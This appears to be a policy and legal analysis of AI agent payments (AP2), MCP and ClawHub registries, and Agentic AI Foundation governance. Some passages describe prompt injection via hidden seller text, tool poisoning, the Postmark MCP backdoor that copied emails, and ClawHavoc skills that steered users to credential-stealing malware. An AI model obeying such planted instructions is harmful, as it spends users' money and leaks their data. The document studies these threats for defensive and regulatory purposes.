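The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for 390 euros, but for 19 March instead of 12 March.

If the buyer was present and approved the order, they signed a mandate with the wrong date. The airline did nothing wrong, and the buyer will probably lose 390 euros. If the buyer only glanced at the screen, as Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests many people would, that may not change the outcome.

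If the buyer was absent and had limited only the price and the airline, every check passes and the airline has again sold what the mandate allowed. If the buyer had approved only the item numbers of flights on 12 March, AP2 requires the airline's software to refuse the order. If the airline accepted it anyway, the mismatch would be strong evidence for a chargeback.

US contract law offers the buyer little help. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of its terms. Section 10 lets an individual undo certain mistakes made while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct it, but here the buyer's own program made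 the mistake. In their comments, the drafters treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results, though they foresaw that courts might reconsider as software became more autonomous.

The buyer could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which sometimes lets one side cancel if the other knew or should have known of the error. But an airline that receives a plain order for 19 March has no reason to suspect an error. Sending it the original request would give it one, which is another argument for keeping the "prompt playback".

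Payment law depends on the card:

- **Debit cards.** The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a US consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, to $50 if the consumer reports a lost card promptly. But the official commentary on its rules says that a consumer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the consumer tells the bank to stop. Regulators had relatives and co-workers in mind. A bank would argue that an agent's provider is in the same position, and the buyer would reply that software is not a person and that a single-use token is not like handing over a card.
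- **Credit cards.** The Truth in Lending Act caps liability for unauthorised use at $50, but doesn't count a purchase as unauthorised if the user of the card had even apparent authority. An agent with a valid mandate looks very much as if it has authority. Cardholders can also dispute goods that weren't delivered as agreed, but the airline will deliver exactly the flight it sold.

US airline rules, which are separate from payment rules, might protect the buyer on a flight to, from or within the US. If the customer books at least a week before departure, the airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation for 24 hours. If the airline allows free cancellation, a buyer who reads the confirmation email the same evening can cancel for a full refund. The US rules would not normally apply to a flight from Lisbon to Berlin, and the EU's 14-day right to cancel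 online purchases does not cover air tickets.

EU payment law still rests on the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The buyer's bank would argue that the open mandate was consent to any payment of up to 400 euros to that airline, and that the date of a flight is a matter between the buyer and the airline.

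The buyer's one technical argument is that PSD2 requires online payments to have strong authentication tied to a specific amount and payee. An open mandate contains only a maximum, so the fingerprint the buyer gave on Monday isn't obviously valid for a charge of exactly 390 euros on Wednesday. Banks can avoid this problem by treating the charge as one the merchant initiates under an earlier authorisation. PSD2 then gives the buyer eight weeks to claim a refund, but only if the amount was higher than the buyer could reasonably have expected, and 390 euros is within the mandate's maximum.

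The only party left who might compensate the buyer is the agent's provider. EU law requires digital services to work as their suppliers describe, so the buyer might get part of a subscription fee back, but national law decides whether the provider also owes 390 euros for the ticket. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial loss. In the US, the provider's liability depends mostly on its terms of service. Few people will hire a lawyer over 390 euros, so the buyer will probably bear the loss unless the provider offers a refund.

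### When a seller's page tricks the agent

Suppose the agent visits a travel website with hidden text telling AI agents they must join a travel club before booking. The agent spends 395 euros on a membership and buys no flight.

AP2's engineers assumed that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so their threat model treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol is designed only to limit what a hijacked agent can buy. If the buyer permitted a single airline, the wallet rejects the payment to the travel club and nobody loses anything. The payment passes all the checks if the buyer permitted any seller and any item, and the loss is 395 euros.

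Under AP2, an agent could spend more than its mandate allows. An open mandate is normally for one purchase, and the agent must not sign a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. But the agent's provider controls the software that enforces this rule. Wallets, networks and processors may reject overlapping orders but don't have to look for them. A badly built agent could therefore buy a membership for 395 euros and then a flight for 390, spending 785 euros under a mandate for 400. AP2 has a limit on total spending, but defines it only for mandates that allow repeated purchases.

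*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a red-teaming study, tested a shopping agent built on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. One attack used planted text to push a chosen product up the agent's ranking, and another extracted sensitive user data. Both needed only simple instructions, and both targeted the model rather than the cryptography. The study used an early version of AP2 and a model that is now old, so its results don't show how often the same attacks would work on a current agent. But they support AP2's assumption that the agent is the weak part. A mandate would not have stopped the first attack, because the promoted product can be well within the buyer's limits.

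The buyer's legal position is stronger here than with the wrong date because the seller caused the mistake, which is a standard reason to cancel a contract. A US credit-card holder can often raise such a claim against the card issuer too, subject to conditions such as the seller's location. With a debit card, the buyer could argue that the transfer was unauthorised because the seller obtained the payment token by fraud, but the bank would answer that the buyer's own agent handed the token over. If the chargeback succeeds, the seller loses the 395 euros, or the seller's bank does if the seller has vanished.

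The European Parliament and EU member states agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of PSD2. It will give refunds to people tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. The refunds wouldn't cover losses that occur because a travel club deceives a program.

The table shows who would probably bear the loss in each version, before any claim against the agent's provider.

| What happened | What the mandates show | Probable loser |
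|---|---|---|
| Buyer approved the 19 March ticket | Approval of that exact ticket | Buyer, €390 |
| Buyer absent, limits on price and airline only | All limits met | Buyer, €390 |
| Buyer absent, only 12 March flights allowed, airline sold 19 March anyway | Item outside the limits | Airline, €390 |
| Travel club, any seller allowed | All limits met | Buyer at first, seller if a dispute succeeds, €395 |
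| Travel club, only one airline allowed | Wallet refused the payment | Nobody |

The agent's provider is not listed in the last column, although its software made every one of these mistakes. That can be defended for the travel club, where the seller is the real culprit, but it is harder to defend for the wrong date, because only the provider could have made the agent read calendars more carefully.

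### Who has to prove what

Both US statutes put the burden on the bank or card issuer to show that a payment was authorised. PSD2 goes further, since a record that someone used the customer's card or app is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. These rules exist because a bank can inspect its own systems and a customer can't.

A signed mandate doesn't override any of this, but it makes the bank's job much easier. Once the bank produces a valid signature over the exact order, the customer has to rebut it, perhaps by showing that the screen displayed something else or that the agent's provider signed without asking. Other parties hold the evidence for that. AP2 lists the agent and the merchant as possible sources of the Checkout Mandate in a dispute, and the agent, wallet, network and processor as sources of the Payment Mandate, but it doesn't list the buyer as a source of either.

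Banks have trusted a record too much before. British banks used to refuse refunds when their systems showed that the thief had entered the correct PIN, assuming the customer must have been careless with it. In 2010 Steven Murdoch, Saar Drimer, Ross Anderson and Mike Bond, at Cambridge, built a device that let a thief use a stolen card without knowing the PIN, while the receipt still showed "Verified by PIN". The card's cryptography was sound, but the engineers had not designed it to protect the result of the PIN check. AP2's provider-signed mandates have a similar gap, because the buyer consents outside anything the signature can verify.

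Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000, which approves a budget but not every choice within it. The standard it reports on would record the terms an agent accepts and stop riskier choices until a person approves them. A refundability warning would have caught the 390-euro ticket if the agent had flagged it, but the wrong date would not have stood out.

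Consumers need evidence too. Without a mandate, the buyer whose agent paid 900 euros despite a 400-euro limit has only a chat log, which the agent's provider controls. A mandate records the limit in a document that neither the provider nor the airline can alter unnoticed, and the wallet should have refused the payment. The merchant's signature also confirms the price and any return policy in the checkout. This is an improvement on an ordinary online purchase for anything the buyer managed to write into the mandate.

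So signed records help buyers only with limits that the format can express, and hurt them otherwise. If AP2 had a standard field for the travel date, the 390-euro loss in the second row of the table would not have happened. The FIDO group could add such fields and require that the buyer get a copy of every mandate and receipt. It could do both without taking a position on liability.

In 2021 guidance, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that network rules less protective than the Electronic Fund Transfer Act don't reduce a bank's duties. The Act also voids any agreement to waive the rights it grants. A card network therefore can't declare a mandate conclusive against a debit-card customer. Under the official commentary, a bank can't use a consumer's negligence to increase their liability for unauthorised transfers, so choosing an agent that is easily tricked shouldn't increase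 the buyer's liability.

This protection applies only if a transfer counts as unauthorised. The National Consumer Law Center and other US consumer groups have backed a bill to extend the Act to payments that a consumer makes because of fraud. The bill was written with bank-transfer scams in mind, and a court would still have to decide whether deceiving a consumer's agent is the same as deceiving the consumer.

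## Registries and marketplaces: who is listed and who is removed

A registry of agents or tools can sometimes keep a dishonest party away from an agent, while payment law divides the loss after they have dealt with each other. The registry's operator decides who may publish, what an entry may offer and when to remove it. These decisions work as safety rules because few users inspect a tool's code.

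### How the official registry admits a server

MCP's maintainers opened the official MCP Registry as a preview on 8 September 2025. Model Context Protocol (2025) presented it as a common source from which companies could build their own catalogues. Each entry lists a server's name, its description and where to get it, such as npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. The Registry does not hold the code itself. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, hosts should use a marketplace that copies the Registry's entries and can add checks or ratings, rather than read the Registry directly.

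Publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under. A developer whose GitHub account is `alice` can publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`, but nothing under another person's account. The owner of example.com can publish under `com.example` by putting a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website and logging in with the matching private key.

The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a recent change that lets only owners of a GitHub organisation publish under its name. Ordinary members could previously publish too, and so overwrite the organisation's servers. The usual interactive login cannot read people's roles, so for now organisations have to publish through GitHub's automation or with a specially created token.

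These checks tie an entry to an account or a domain, which makes impersonation harder, but they don't assess the owner's intentions. A stranger can't publish under a mail company's domain, but can open a GitHub account and use the company's name after the slash in the entry's name.

The login software also had a flaw before version 1.7.6, according to *MCP Registry OIDC Token Replay*, a page by the security vendor PolicyLayer. It accepted GitHub login tokens meant for any registry running the same software, so the operator of a rogue registry could reuse a publisher's token on another registry and publish under that publisher's name. MCP's own authorization rules forbid servers from accepting tokens that weren't meant for them.

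### What the maintainers remove and what they postponed

Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't function. They leave up buggy servers, and even those with security vulnerabilities. They warn users to assume little or no moderation.

Anyone can use GitHub to flag a server listed in the registry. If the registry's maintainers agree, they change the server's status to "deleted", but its details usually remain available and each marketplace decides whether to stop listing it. A publisher who objects can open a GitHub issue. The policy doesn't set a deadline for a reply, require anyone to notify the publisher of a removal, or specify who decides the appeal.

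The early discussions included two more demanding checks: scanning servers' source code and defending against tool poisoning, in which a server's author hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Socket reported that Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP, who led the initial work, told other developers that the project was "deferring opportunities like source code scanning, tool poisoning countermeasures, etc." until after the first version.

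The maintainers have not announced a date for either check. Model Context Protocol's charter for the registry group, dated 8 April 2026, lists work on uptime, issue triage and outreach but not scanning, and it gives no target date for ending the preview. The roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) published after the July release has five priority areas, none of which includes registry scanning. Proposals outside those areas can still succeed, but they must compete for scarce reviewing time.

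A separate security group has taken up part of the problem. The topics on its Model Context Protocol page include unsigned packages, misleadingly similar names and changes made to a server after approval. The group hasn't decided whether to treat such a change as a new version, a reason for fresh approval or a security incident. It can recommend requirements, but the registry group runs the service.

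For now, the maintainers leave scanning to package stores such as npm and to downstream marketplaces. This avoids duplicated work and suits a small team whose Registry holds no code. It is safe only if somebody else does the scanning, and OX Security's tests suggest that many marketplaces don't scan.

### The Postmark case

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Postmark kept an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm by September 2025, so the name was free there. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied the code and uploaded it to npm on 15 September as `postmark-mcp`. Fifteen versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

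By the dates in The Hacker News (2025), the malicious version of the Postmark impostor appeared on 17 September, two days after the first upload. That left little time for the package to build a reputation, so users were more likely relying on Postmark's name, on code that Postmark had written, and perhaps on the developer's other 31 packages. Postmark nevertheless said that the impostor "built trust over 15 versions", a phrase that Bucknall and colleagues repeat, and Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, warned of tools that stay legitimate for months.

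Koi's monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 because its behaviour had changed, and the company's researchers then found the added line of code. An approval prompt would not have revealed it, because the server added the extra recipient after receiving the assistant's request to send an ordinary email.

Nobody has established how many people were affected. The Hacker News gave a total of 1,643 downloads. Koi's estimate of about 300 organisations assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and counts each download as a separate organisation, so the real number could be much lower. Koi's figure of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day depends on the same estimate.

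npm had the power to remove the package. When npm confirms a malware report, it takes the package down, leaves a placeholder and publishes a warning, and it may ban the account. In this case, the developer deleted the package after Koi asked for an explanation. Postmark could only warn its customers. MCP's maintainers had no authority over npm, and could at most have marked an entry in their own week-old Registry as deleted. Even after the package was removed from npm, installed copies would keep forwarding mail until users uninstalled them.

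### Hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub

A much larger case came to light on 1 February 2026 at ClawHub, the main marketplace for the personal AI agent OpenClaw. ClawHub lists skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular job. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then available and classed 341 (about 12%) as malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit and narrated the report, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

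A typical ClawHavoc skill posed as a cryptocurrency tracker or a video summariser. Its instructions told the user to install a "prerequisite" from another website, and the prerequisite was malware that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the malware was hosted elsewhere, the skill itself could look like harmless documentation. On Windows, the malware came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't open.

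Other researchers got very different totals. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports a count by the security team Antiy CERT, and Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, cites one by Bitdefender. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a separate scan of a historical copy of ClawHub.

| Count | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
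| Koi, 1 February | 341 of 2,857 | Every skill then listed |
| Koi, 16 February | 824, with over 10,700 listed | Continued scanning as ClawHub grew |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | At least 1,184 | Skills traced to twelve publisher accounts |
| Bitdefender, early February | About 17% | Skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats* | 76 | Cases confirmed by hand, with many flagged skills not reviewed |

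Koi's 341 is the most useful figure because Koi examined the whole marketplace on a known date. Antiy's total is hard to reconcile with it, since Koi's count was still lower than Antiy's eleven days later. Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had already removed. Copies can also inflate a total, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats* counted a skill again if an attacker republished it under another name. None of these figures is the number of victims, and download counts would be a poor substitute because the attackers inflated those too.

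To publish on ClawHub, an attacker needed one file and an account more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* argues that nobody could have told the twelve accounts apart from honest newcomers in advance. That seems right for the first few uploads, but a single account published 677 skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) found an average of 1.7 ClawHub listings per publisher in a sample from July and August. A cap on uploads from new accounts would have been a simple obstacle, although a determined attacker could have opened more accounts.

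### What the directories' written rules require

ClawHub has since started scanning skills automatically with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. OpenClaw automatically approves a skill if the result is "benign", adds a warning if it is "suspicious" and blocks downloads if it is "malicious". OpenClaw cautions that a clean scan doesn't prove a skill is safe, which is sensible because ClawHavoc hid its malware on other websites.

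The table compares ClawHub's published rules with those of the official Registry, including Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025).

| | Official MCP Registry | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Control of a GitHub account or web domain | An account over a week old, as of February 2026 |
| Grounds for removal or a report | Illegal content, malware, spam, servers that don't function | Include impersonation, misleading descriptions and undeclared permissions |
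| Review before listing | Name and format | Automated malware scan |
| Notice | No duty to notify in the moderation policy | Owners may see why a listing is on hold; some get a warning before a ban |
| Appeal | A GitHub issue | A rescan, an appeal or an email |
| Liability | No warranties and no responsibility for listed servers | No maintenance or repair of other people's code |

ClawHub's system gives publishers more ways to respond, but relies more on automation. OpenClaw checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can issue a warning automatically. It may then ban a publisher who is still above the threshold in a later scan. According to the OpenClaw guide on trust, owners can request a rescan from the command line and "may be able" to appeal when their content is moderated. ClawHub tells users to contact the publisher about vulnerabilities in a skill's own code, but in a case like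 ClawHavoc the publisher is the attacker.

OpenAI and Anthropic run more selective directories. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's app directory to submissions in December 2025, its guidelines required developers to verify their identity or business. OpenAI also locked an app's tool names and descriptions after approval and required a new review to change them. The lock directly defends against poisoned descriptions, but it wouldn't have caught the Postmark backdoor, which changed the code behind an unchanged tool. The guidelines let OpenAI remove an app at any time without notice, though the developer could appeal.

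Anthropic's 2025 directory policy excluded servers that transfer money or cryptocurrency. It also required developers to label each tool with MCP's risk annotations, which the protocol leaves optional. A directory can thus make an optional feature a condition of reaching users, without any change to the specification.

### Open listing or a gatekeeper

An open registry lets an unknown developer reach users without asking a competitor for permission, but it also makes fraud easier. A gatekeeper can demand proof of identity and reject dangerous functions, but thorough review takes time. *Context Matters* (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from several marketplaces and GitHub. Reviewing each skill once for ten minutes would take nearly 40,000 hours. Anthropic's much smaller directory avoids this problem by excluding most servers.

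Approval also goes out of date when a skill changes after review. *Context Matters* found that GitHub hosts most skills, while the marketplaces mainly help people find them. It also demonstrated how an attacker could hijack skills in two marketplaces. A marketplace could reduce this risk by recording a fingerprint of the version it checked and refusing to install any other version until it has reviewed the change. This rule leaves the operator little room for favouritism, unlike a judgment about quality.

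Favouritism matters because many gatekeepers sell competing products. OpenAI decides which other companies' services appear inside ChatGPT. GitHub's directory, announced in *Meet the GitHub MCP Registry*, includes GitHub's own server alongside those of partners such as Dynatrace. If such a company rejected a rival as unsafe, outsiders could not easily tell whether safety was the real reason.

Criteria that look neutral can favour established projects. Stacklok accepts only projects with certain open-source licences into its ToolHive registry, and its criteria outline a scoring system with minimum numbers of GitHub stars and maintainers. These measures have some value because abandoned projects are a security risk. But fraudsters can buy stars, and new developers start with few.

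The two leads of the official registry group come from Stacklok and PulseMCP, which both run their own catalogues. If the official Registry offered scanning and ratings, those catalogues might be worth less. There is no evidence that this influenced the postponement, and people who run catalogues are obvious candidates to build one. The group's charter also forbids it to rank servers. Still, a decision to leave security checks to downstream companies deserves more explanation when people from two of those companies lead the group.

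*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) contrasts Agentverse, an open platform with over 36,000 registered agents, with the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It criticises the clouds for proprietary identity systems and closed discovery, but also finds that Agentverse has few built-in governance controls. A company that leaves a closed catalogue may therefore have to supply its own controls.

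### Whether the Digital Services Act applies

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to nearly all online intermediaries since February 2024, including foreign ones that serve people in the EU. Its duties depend on the type of service:

- **Hosting services** store information for their users. They must let people report illegal content, and must give a publisher reasons for removing or hiding an entry as illegal or against their terms.
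- **Online platforms** also make that information public. They must offer a free complaint system for at least six months after a decision, and can't leave complaints entirely to software. Publishers can also go to an outside dispute body.
- **Platforms where consumers buy from traders** must collect details such as a trader's name, address and payment account before letting the trader sell, and try to check them.

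Most companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt from the duties on complaints and traders, but they still have to give reasons.

A public directory of agent tools fits the definition of an online platform in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) quite well. The European Commission has designated Apple's App Store and Google Play as very large online platforms, so a catalogue of software can qualify. Whether the official MCP Registry qualifies is less clear, because the DSA covers services "normally provided for remuneration" and the Registry is free. Its non-profit setting probably doesn't exclude it, since the Commission also designated Wikipedia. The Registry's choice of California law would not override the DSA.

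If the DSA applies, the Registry's moderation policy does not meet its requirements. When the maintainers mark a server as deleted, they should give its publisher the facts, the rule they applied and the ways to challenge the decision. A GitHub issue could serve as the complaint channel if a person had to answer it with reasons. OpenAI could still remove an app without warning, but it would have to explain the removal to the developer by the time it took effect.

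The duty to give reasons is weaker against anticompetitive exclusion. It covers restrictions based on illegality or a breach of terms, so it may not apply when a company drops a rival's app for openly commercial reasons. It is also unclear whether rejecting an app that has never been listed counts as a restriction, so a developer might have better protection once its app is listed than when it first applies.

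The rules on traders would have done little about ClawHavoc. They apply where consumers can enter into contracts with businesses, and an anonymous account offering a free skill doesn't present itself as a business. They also don't cover a cloud marketplace that sells only to companies.

The DSA does not require directories to scan everything they list, and it bars EU governments from requiring general monitoring. A host is normally not liable for illegal material until it learns of it, and then must act quickly to keep that protection. Koi gave ClawHub its full list of malicious skills, so an operator in ClawHub's position that was covered by the DSA could not have left them up and claimed ignorance.

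## The Agentic AI Foundation: who decides

Eight engineers decide what MCP requires. Two of them hold their positions for life and can overrule the other six. The Agentic AI Foundation, to which Anthropic donated the protocol, doesn't vote on the text. Its board controls the budget and reviews projects for hosting, and eight companies are entitled to all but one of the seats. A2A joined the same foundation in August 2026 but has its own technical committee.

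### Eight companies and one shared seat

Anthropic founded the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Block and other companies. Anthropic contributed MCP, Block contributed goose (a program that runs agents), and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md (a standard file of instructions for coding agents). In the foundation's announcement, OpenAI's Nick Cooper said this would help establish "open, transparent practices". Legally, the foundation is a directed fund, a budget within the Linux Foundation with its own charter and paying members.

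The table gives the Agentic AI Foundation dues for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay between $5,000 and $20,000 more.

| Tier | Dues | Seats on the Governing Board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One in total, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | None |
| Associate (non-profits, universities, government bodies) | Free | None |

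The charter allows at most eight platinum members. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held all eight places since the launch. So when Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo joined in August 2026, gold was the highest tier open to them.

The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) put the membership at 247 that month. The eight platinum members make up 3.2% of the membership and are entitled to eight of the nine board seats, or 89%. The other 239 members share one seat, and silver and associate members have no say in who fills it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists eight people, none from Block. If Block's seat is vacant, platinum members hold seven of the eight filled seats, or 87.5%.

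The gap in influence between platinum and gold members is wider than their dues explain, though companies that pay more usually get more say in an industry foundation. At current prices, the eight platinum members pay $2.8 million in total. The 18 gold members that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) welcomed in February alone would pay $3.6 million, but they share one seat with every other gold member.

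A separate Technical Committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications. It consists of one representative from each platinum member. The Agentic AI Foundation records the committee's fortnightly meetings and lets anyone watch. Bucknall and colleagues found that the committee's chair is a lead maintainer of MCP and its co-chair is a core maintainer. Cooper, a core maintainer of MCP, sits on both the committee and the board.

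### The three-year veto

The charter also sets a three-year "startup period" during which any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new rules or policies, a higher cap on platinum members, and the admission of further projects. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power, but not Google, which created A2A and had already given it to the Linux Foundation in 2025.

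If the period began at the launch, it ends in December 2028. Until then, the other members can't open up the board unless all three companies agree. When A2A joined, the Agentic AI Foundation argued that competitors can only cooperate under "governance that no single participant controls." That fairly describes the board's seats, since no company has more than one, but each of the three companies also has a veto it can use alone.

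A company that gives away a valuable project may fear that new members will soon rewrite the terms, and a temporary veto makes donating less risky. Extending the veto to the admission of other projects is harder to justify, because some of them could compete with the donors' own.

### Who runs MCP

The donation did not change who writes the protocol. The Model Context Protocol governance page describes a hierarchy in which maintainers look after particular components, six core maintainers decide on the specification, and two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say. A lead can veto any decision, appoint or remove core maintainers, and act alone where core maintainers would need several approvals. The page calls this role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking open-source term.

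The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal that set out the project's roles calls the lead's position "a lifetime appointment reserved for project founders". Delimarsky was not a founder, but Justin Spahr-Summers, who invented MCP with Soria Parra at Anthropic, stepped down as lead, and under the succession rules the remaining lead chooses the replacement. If both leads left, the core maintainers would have 30 days to choose a successor by majority vote, and would run the project by two-thirds vote in the meantime.

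Delimarsky works for Anthropic, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) announcement of his promotion, and previously worked for Microsoft. Among the core maintainers, Clare Liguori works for AWS and Cooper works for OpenAI. Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone in MCP's leadership worked for one of the eight platinum companies.

Nobody clearly has the power to dismiss a lead maintainer. The Model Context Protocol page on roles allows a role to be revoked for misconduct or long inactivity "following appropriate review", but doesn't specify who would review a lead. Core maintainers can declare a lead unable to continue only if the lead cannot give notice, for example because of serious illness.

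Only the leads can propose an amendment to MCP's governance rules. It then needs a comment period of at least five days, approval by two thirds of the core maintainers in a recorded vote, and the consent of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that MCP legally belongs to. The leads count as core maintainers, so two thirds means six votes out of eight, and any three core maintainers can block an amendment. However, the leads can remove core maintainers. Dismissing three colleagues to win a vote would cause an outcry, and under the rules, leads should explain their reasoning in public. Still, the consent of LF Projects is the only formal check that the leads can't remove by themselves.

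Soria Parra wrote the amendment rules and sponsored the proposal that introduced them. In *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (2025), he argued that letting only leads propose amendments would prevent constant rule changes. He considered electing new leads but thought an election could be slow and disruptive at a critical moment. He also rejected a 30-day comment period as excessive because he said five days allows for at least one meeting of the core maintainers. But the maintainers meet every two weeks, so a five-day period can fall between meetings.

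### From proposal to protocol

Changes to MCP start as Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). When the maintainers introduced them, Model Context Protocol (2025) described SEPs as the main way "for anyone to propose changes to MCP". The proposer filed an issue on GitHub, and a maintainer who liked the idea could sponsor it.

SEP-1850, a proposal to change the proposal process, shows how quickly that process could work. Submitted on 20 November 2025, it would move SEPs from GitHub's issue list into files next to the specification, which would preserve a history of every edit. Under the Model Context Protocol text, an author drafts the file, opens a pull request and finds a maintainer to sponsor it. The core maintainers accepted SEP-1850 on 28 November by eight votes to none. It needed no new software, so it moved faster than most proposals. Van Gent's proposal to phase out sampling took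 about three and a half months from draft to release.

The maintainers changed the procedure again in autumn 2026. Van Gent, a core maintainer, submitted SEP-3398 on 17 September, and the Model Context Protocol index later listed it as accepted. A single maintainer can no longer sponsor a proposal, which now needs the backing of a working group or, exceptionally, of the core maintainers together. The Model Context Protocol blog announced on 11 November that new versions would come out every March and September, and that release managers would coordinate the work. The leads kept all their powers, and the core maintainers still decide which proposals to accept.

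Suppose a consumer organisation now wants MCP to require, rather than recommend, that a human can deny tool calls. According to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The organisation takes the idea to the group that covers the subject. The closest is probably the interest group on tool annotations, but interest groups can't sponsor proposals, so it would have to start a working group. Under the rules on roles, a new group needs the support of two core maintainers or one lead.
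2. The working group agrees to sponsor the proposal, and the author builds a prototype. A document without working code isn't enough.
3. Someone opens the pull request. Only members of the project's GitHub organisation can do this, so a newcomer would ask the group's leaders.
4. The sponsor puts the proposal on the core maintainers' agenda. They accept it, reject it or send it back with comments.
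5. After acceptance, the author adds the final wording and a conformance test. A file must link every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal to a check, or explain why there is none.
6. The new rule comes out in the next release.

A proposal that hasn't found a sponsor after 180 days goes dormant, though its author can revive it. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, but proposals for it must be finished by mid-January, so September 2027 would be a more realistic target. The organisation will probably wait longer if its idea falls outside the roadmap's priority areas.

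The test requirement is sensible, because developers often ignore rules that nobody checks. But it works better for rules about message formats than for rules about consent. A test program can easily detect a missing field, but it would have to operate a host's screens to find out whether a user can say no. The maintainers allow exceptions for rules that are hard to test, so the requirement wouldn't stop the consumer organisation's proposal, but the author would have more to explain.

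### A2A's steering committee

Eight companies sit on A2A's technical steering committee. Seven are those that the Agentic AI Foundation lists as having been founding organisations when A2A moved to the Linux Foundation, and the eighth is IBM.

The foundation's announcement of the August 2026 move does not mention any change to this committee. MCP kept its own maintainers when it joined, so A2A's committee has probably stayed in charge of its specification too. The organisation around it did change, however. Only Google, Microsoft and AWS are both on the committee and platinum members of the foundation. Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow help decide what A2A requires but have no guaranteed seat on the board that controls the foundation's budget, and they can't buy one while the cap remains. Anthropic and OpenAI have board seats and charter vetoes but no place on A2A's committee.

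### Other foundations made different choices

Bucknall and colleagues compare the foundation with two others inside the Linux Foundation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a widely used machine-learning toolkit. All three give each platinum member a board seat, but they differ in who else gets one.

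| | Agentic AI Foundation | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold members' board seats | One in total | One per five members, at most three | One per three members |
| Silver members' board seats | None | One per ten members, at most three | One per ten members, at most three |
| Other board seats | None | Four, for technical contributors and users | Two, for associate members and the technical council |
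| Main technical body | Platinum members only | Members chosen by the board, users, project maintainers and the body itself | Platinum and gold members, plus hosted projects |
| Cap on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
| Veto for project donors | For three years | None | None |

The 18 gold members that joined the Agentic AI Foundation in February would have three board seats under the CNCF's rules and six under PyTorch's. The CNCF's charter lists neutrality among its values and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. The CNCF also has a separate body for organisations that use its software but don't sell it, so a bank that relies on Kubernetes can have a say without competing for influence with the companies that sell it cloud services.

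The individual projects differ as well. Active contributors to Kubernetes elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch, like MCP, has a benevolent dictator, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the Agentic AI Foundation, the newest of the three. The CNCF dates from 2015, and its current charter may well be more open than its first. The Agentic AI Foundation may loosen its rules too, and its vetoes at least have an end date. But Bucknall and colleagues found no end date for the platinum cap or the lead maintainers' powers. PyTorch's removal rule also shows that a project can have a single leader and still be able to remove that person.

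### Three kinds of legitimacy

Political scientists have terms for judging institutions that nobody elected. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, where decisions reflect the views of the people they affect, from output legitimacy, where the results serve those people's interests. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process in between, including whether it is transparent and whether anyone has to answer for the decisions.

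Bucknall and colleagues assess MCP's input and throughput legitimacy but not its output legitimacy. Open meetings and outside contributions may increase input legitimacy, while the platinum cap and the narrow board reduce it. On throughput, they credit MCP with developing its specification in public but note that the community can't hold the leaders to account for their decisions.

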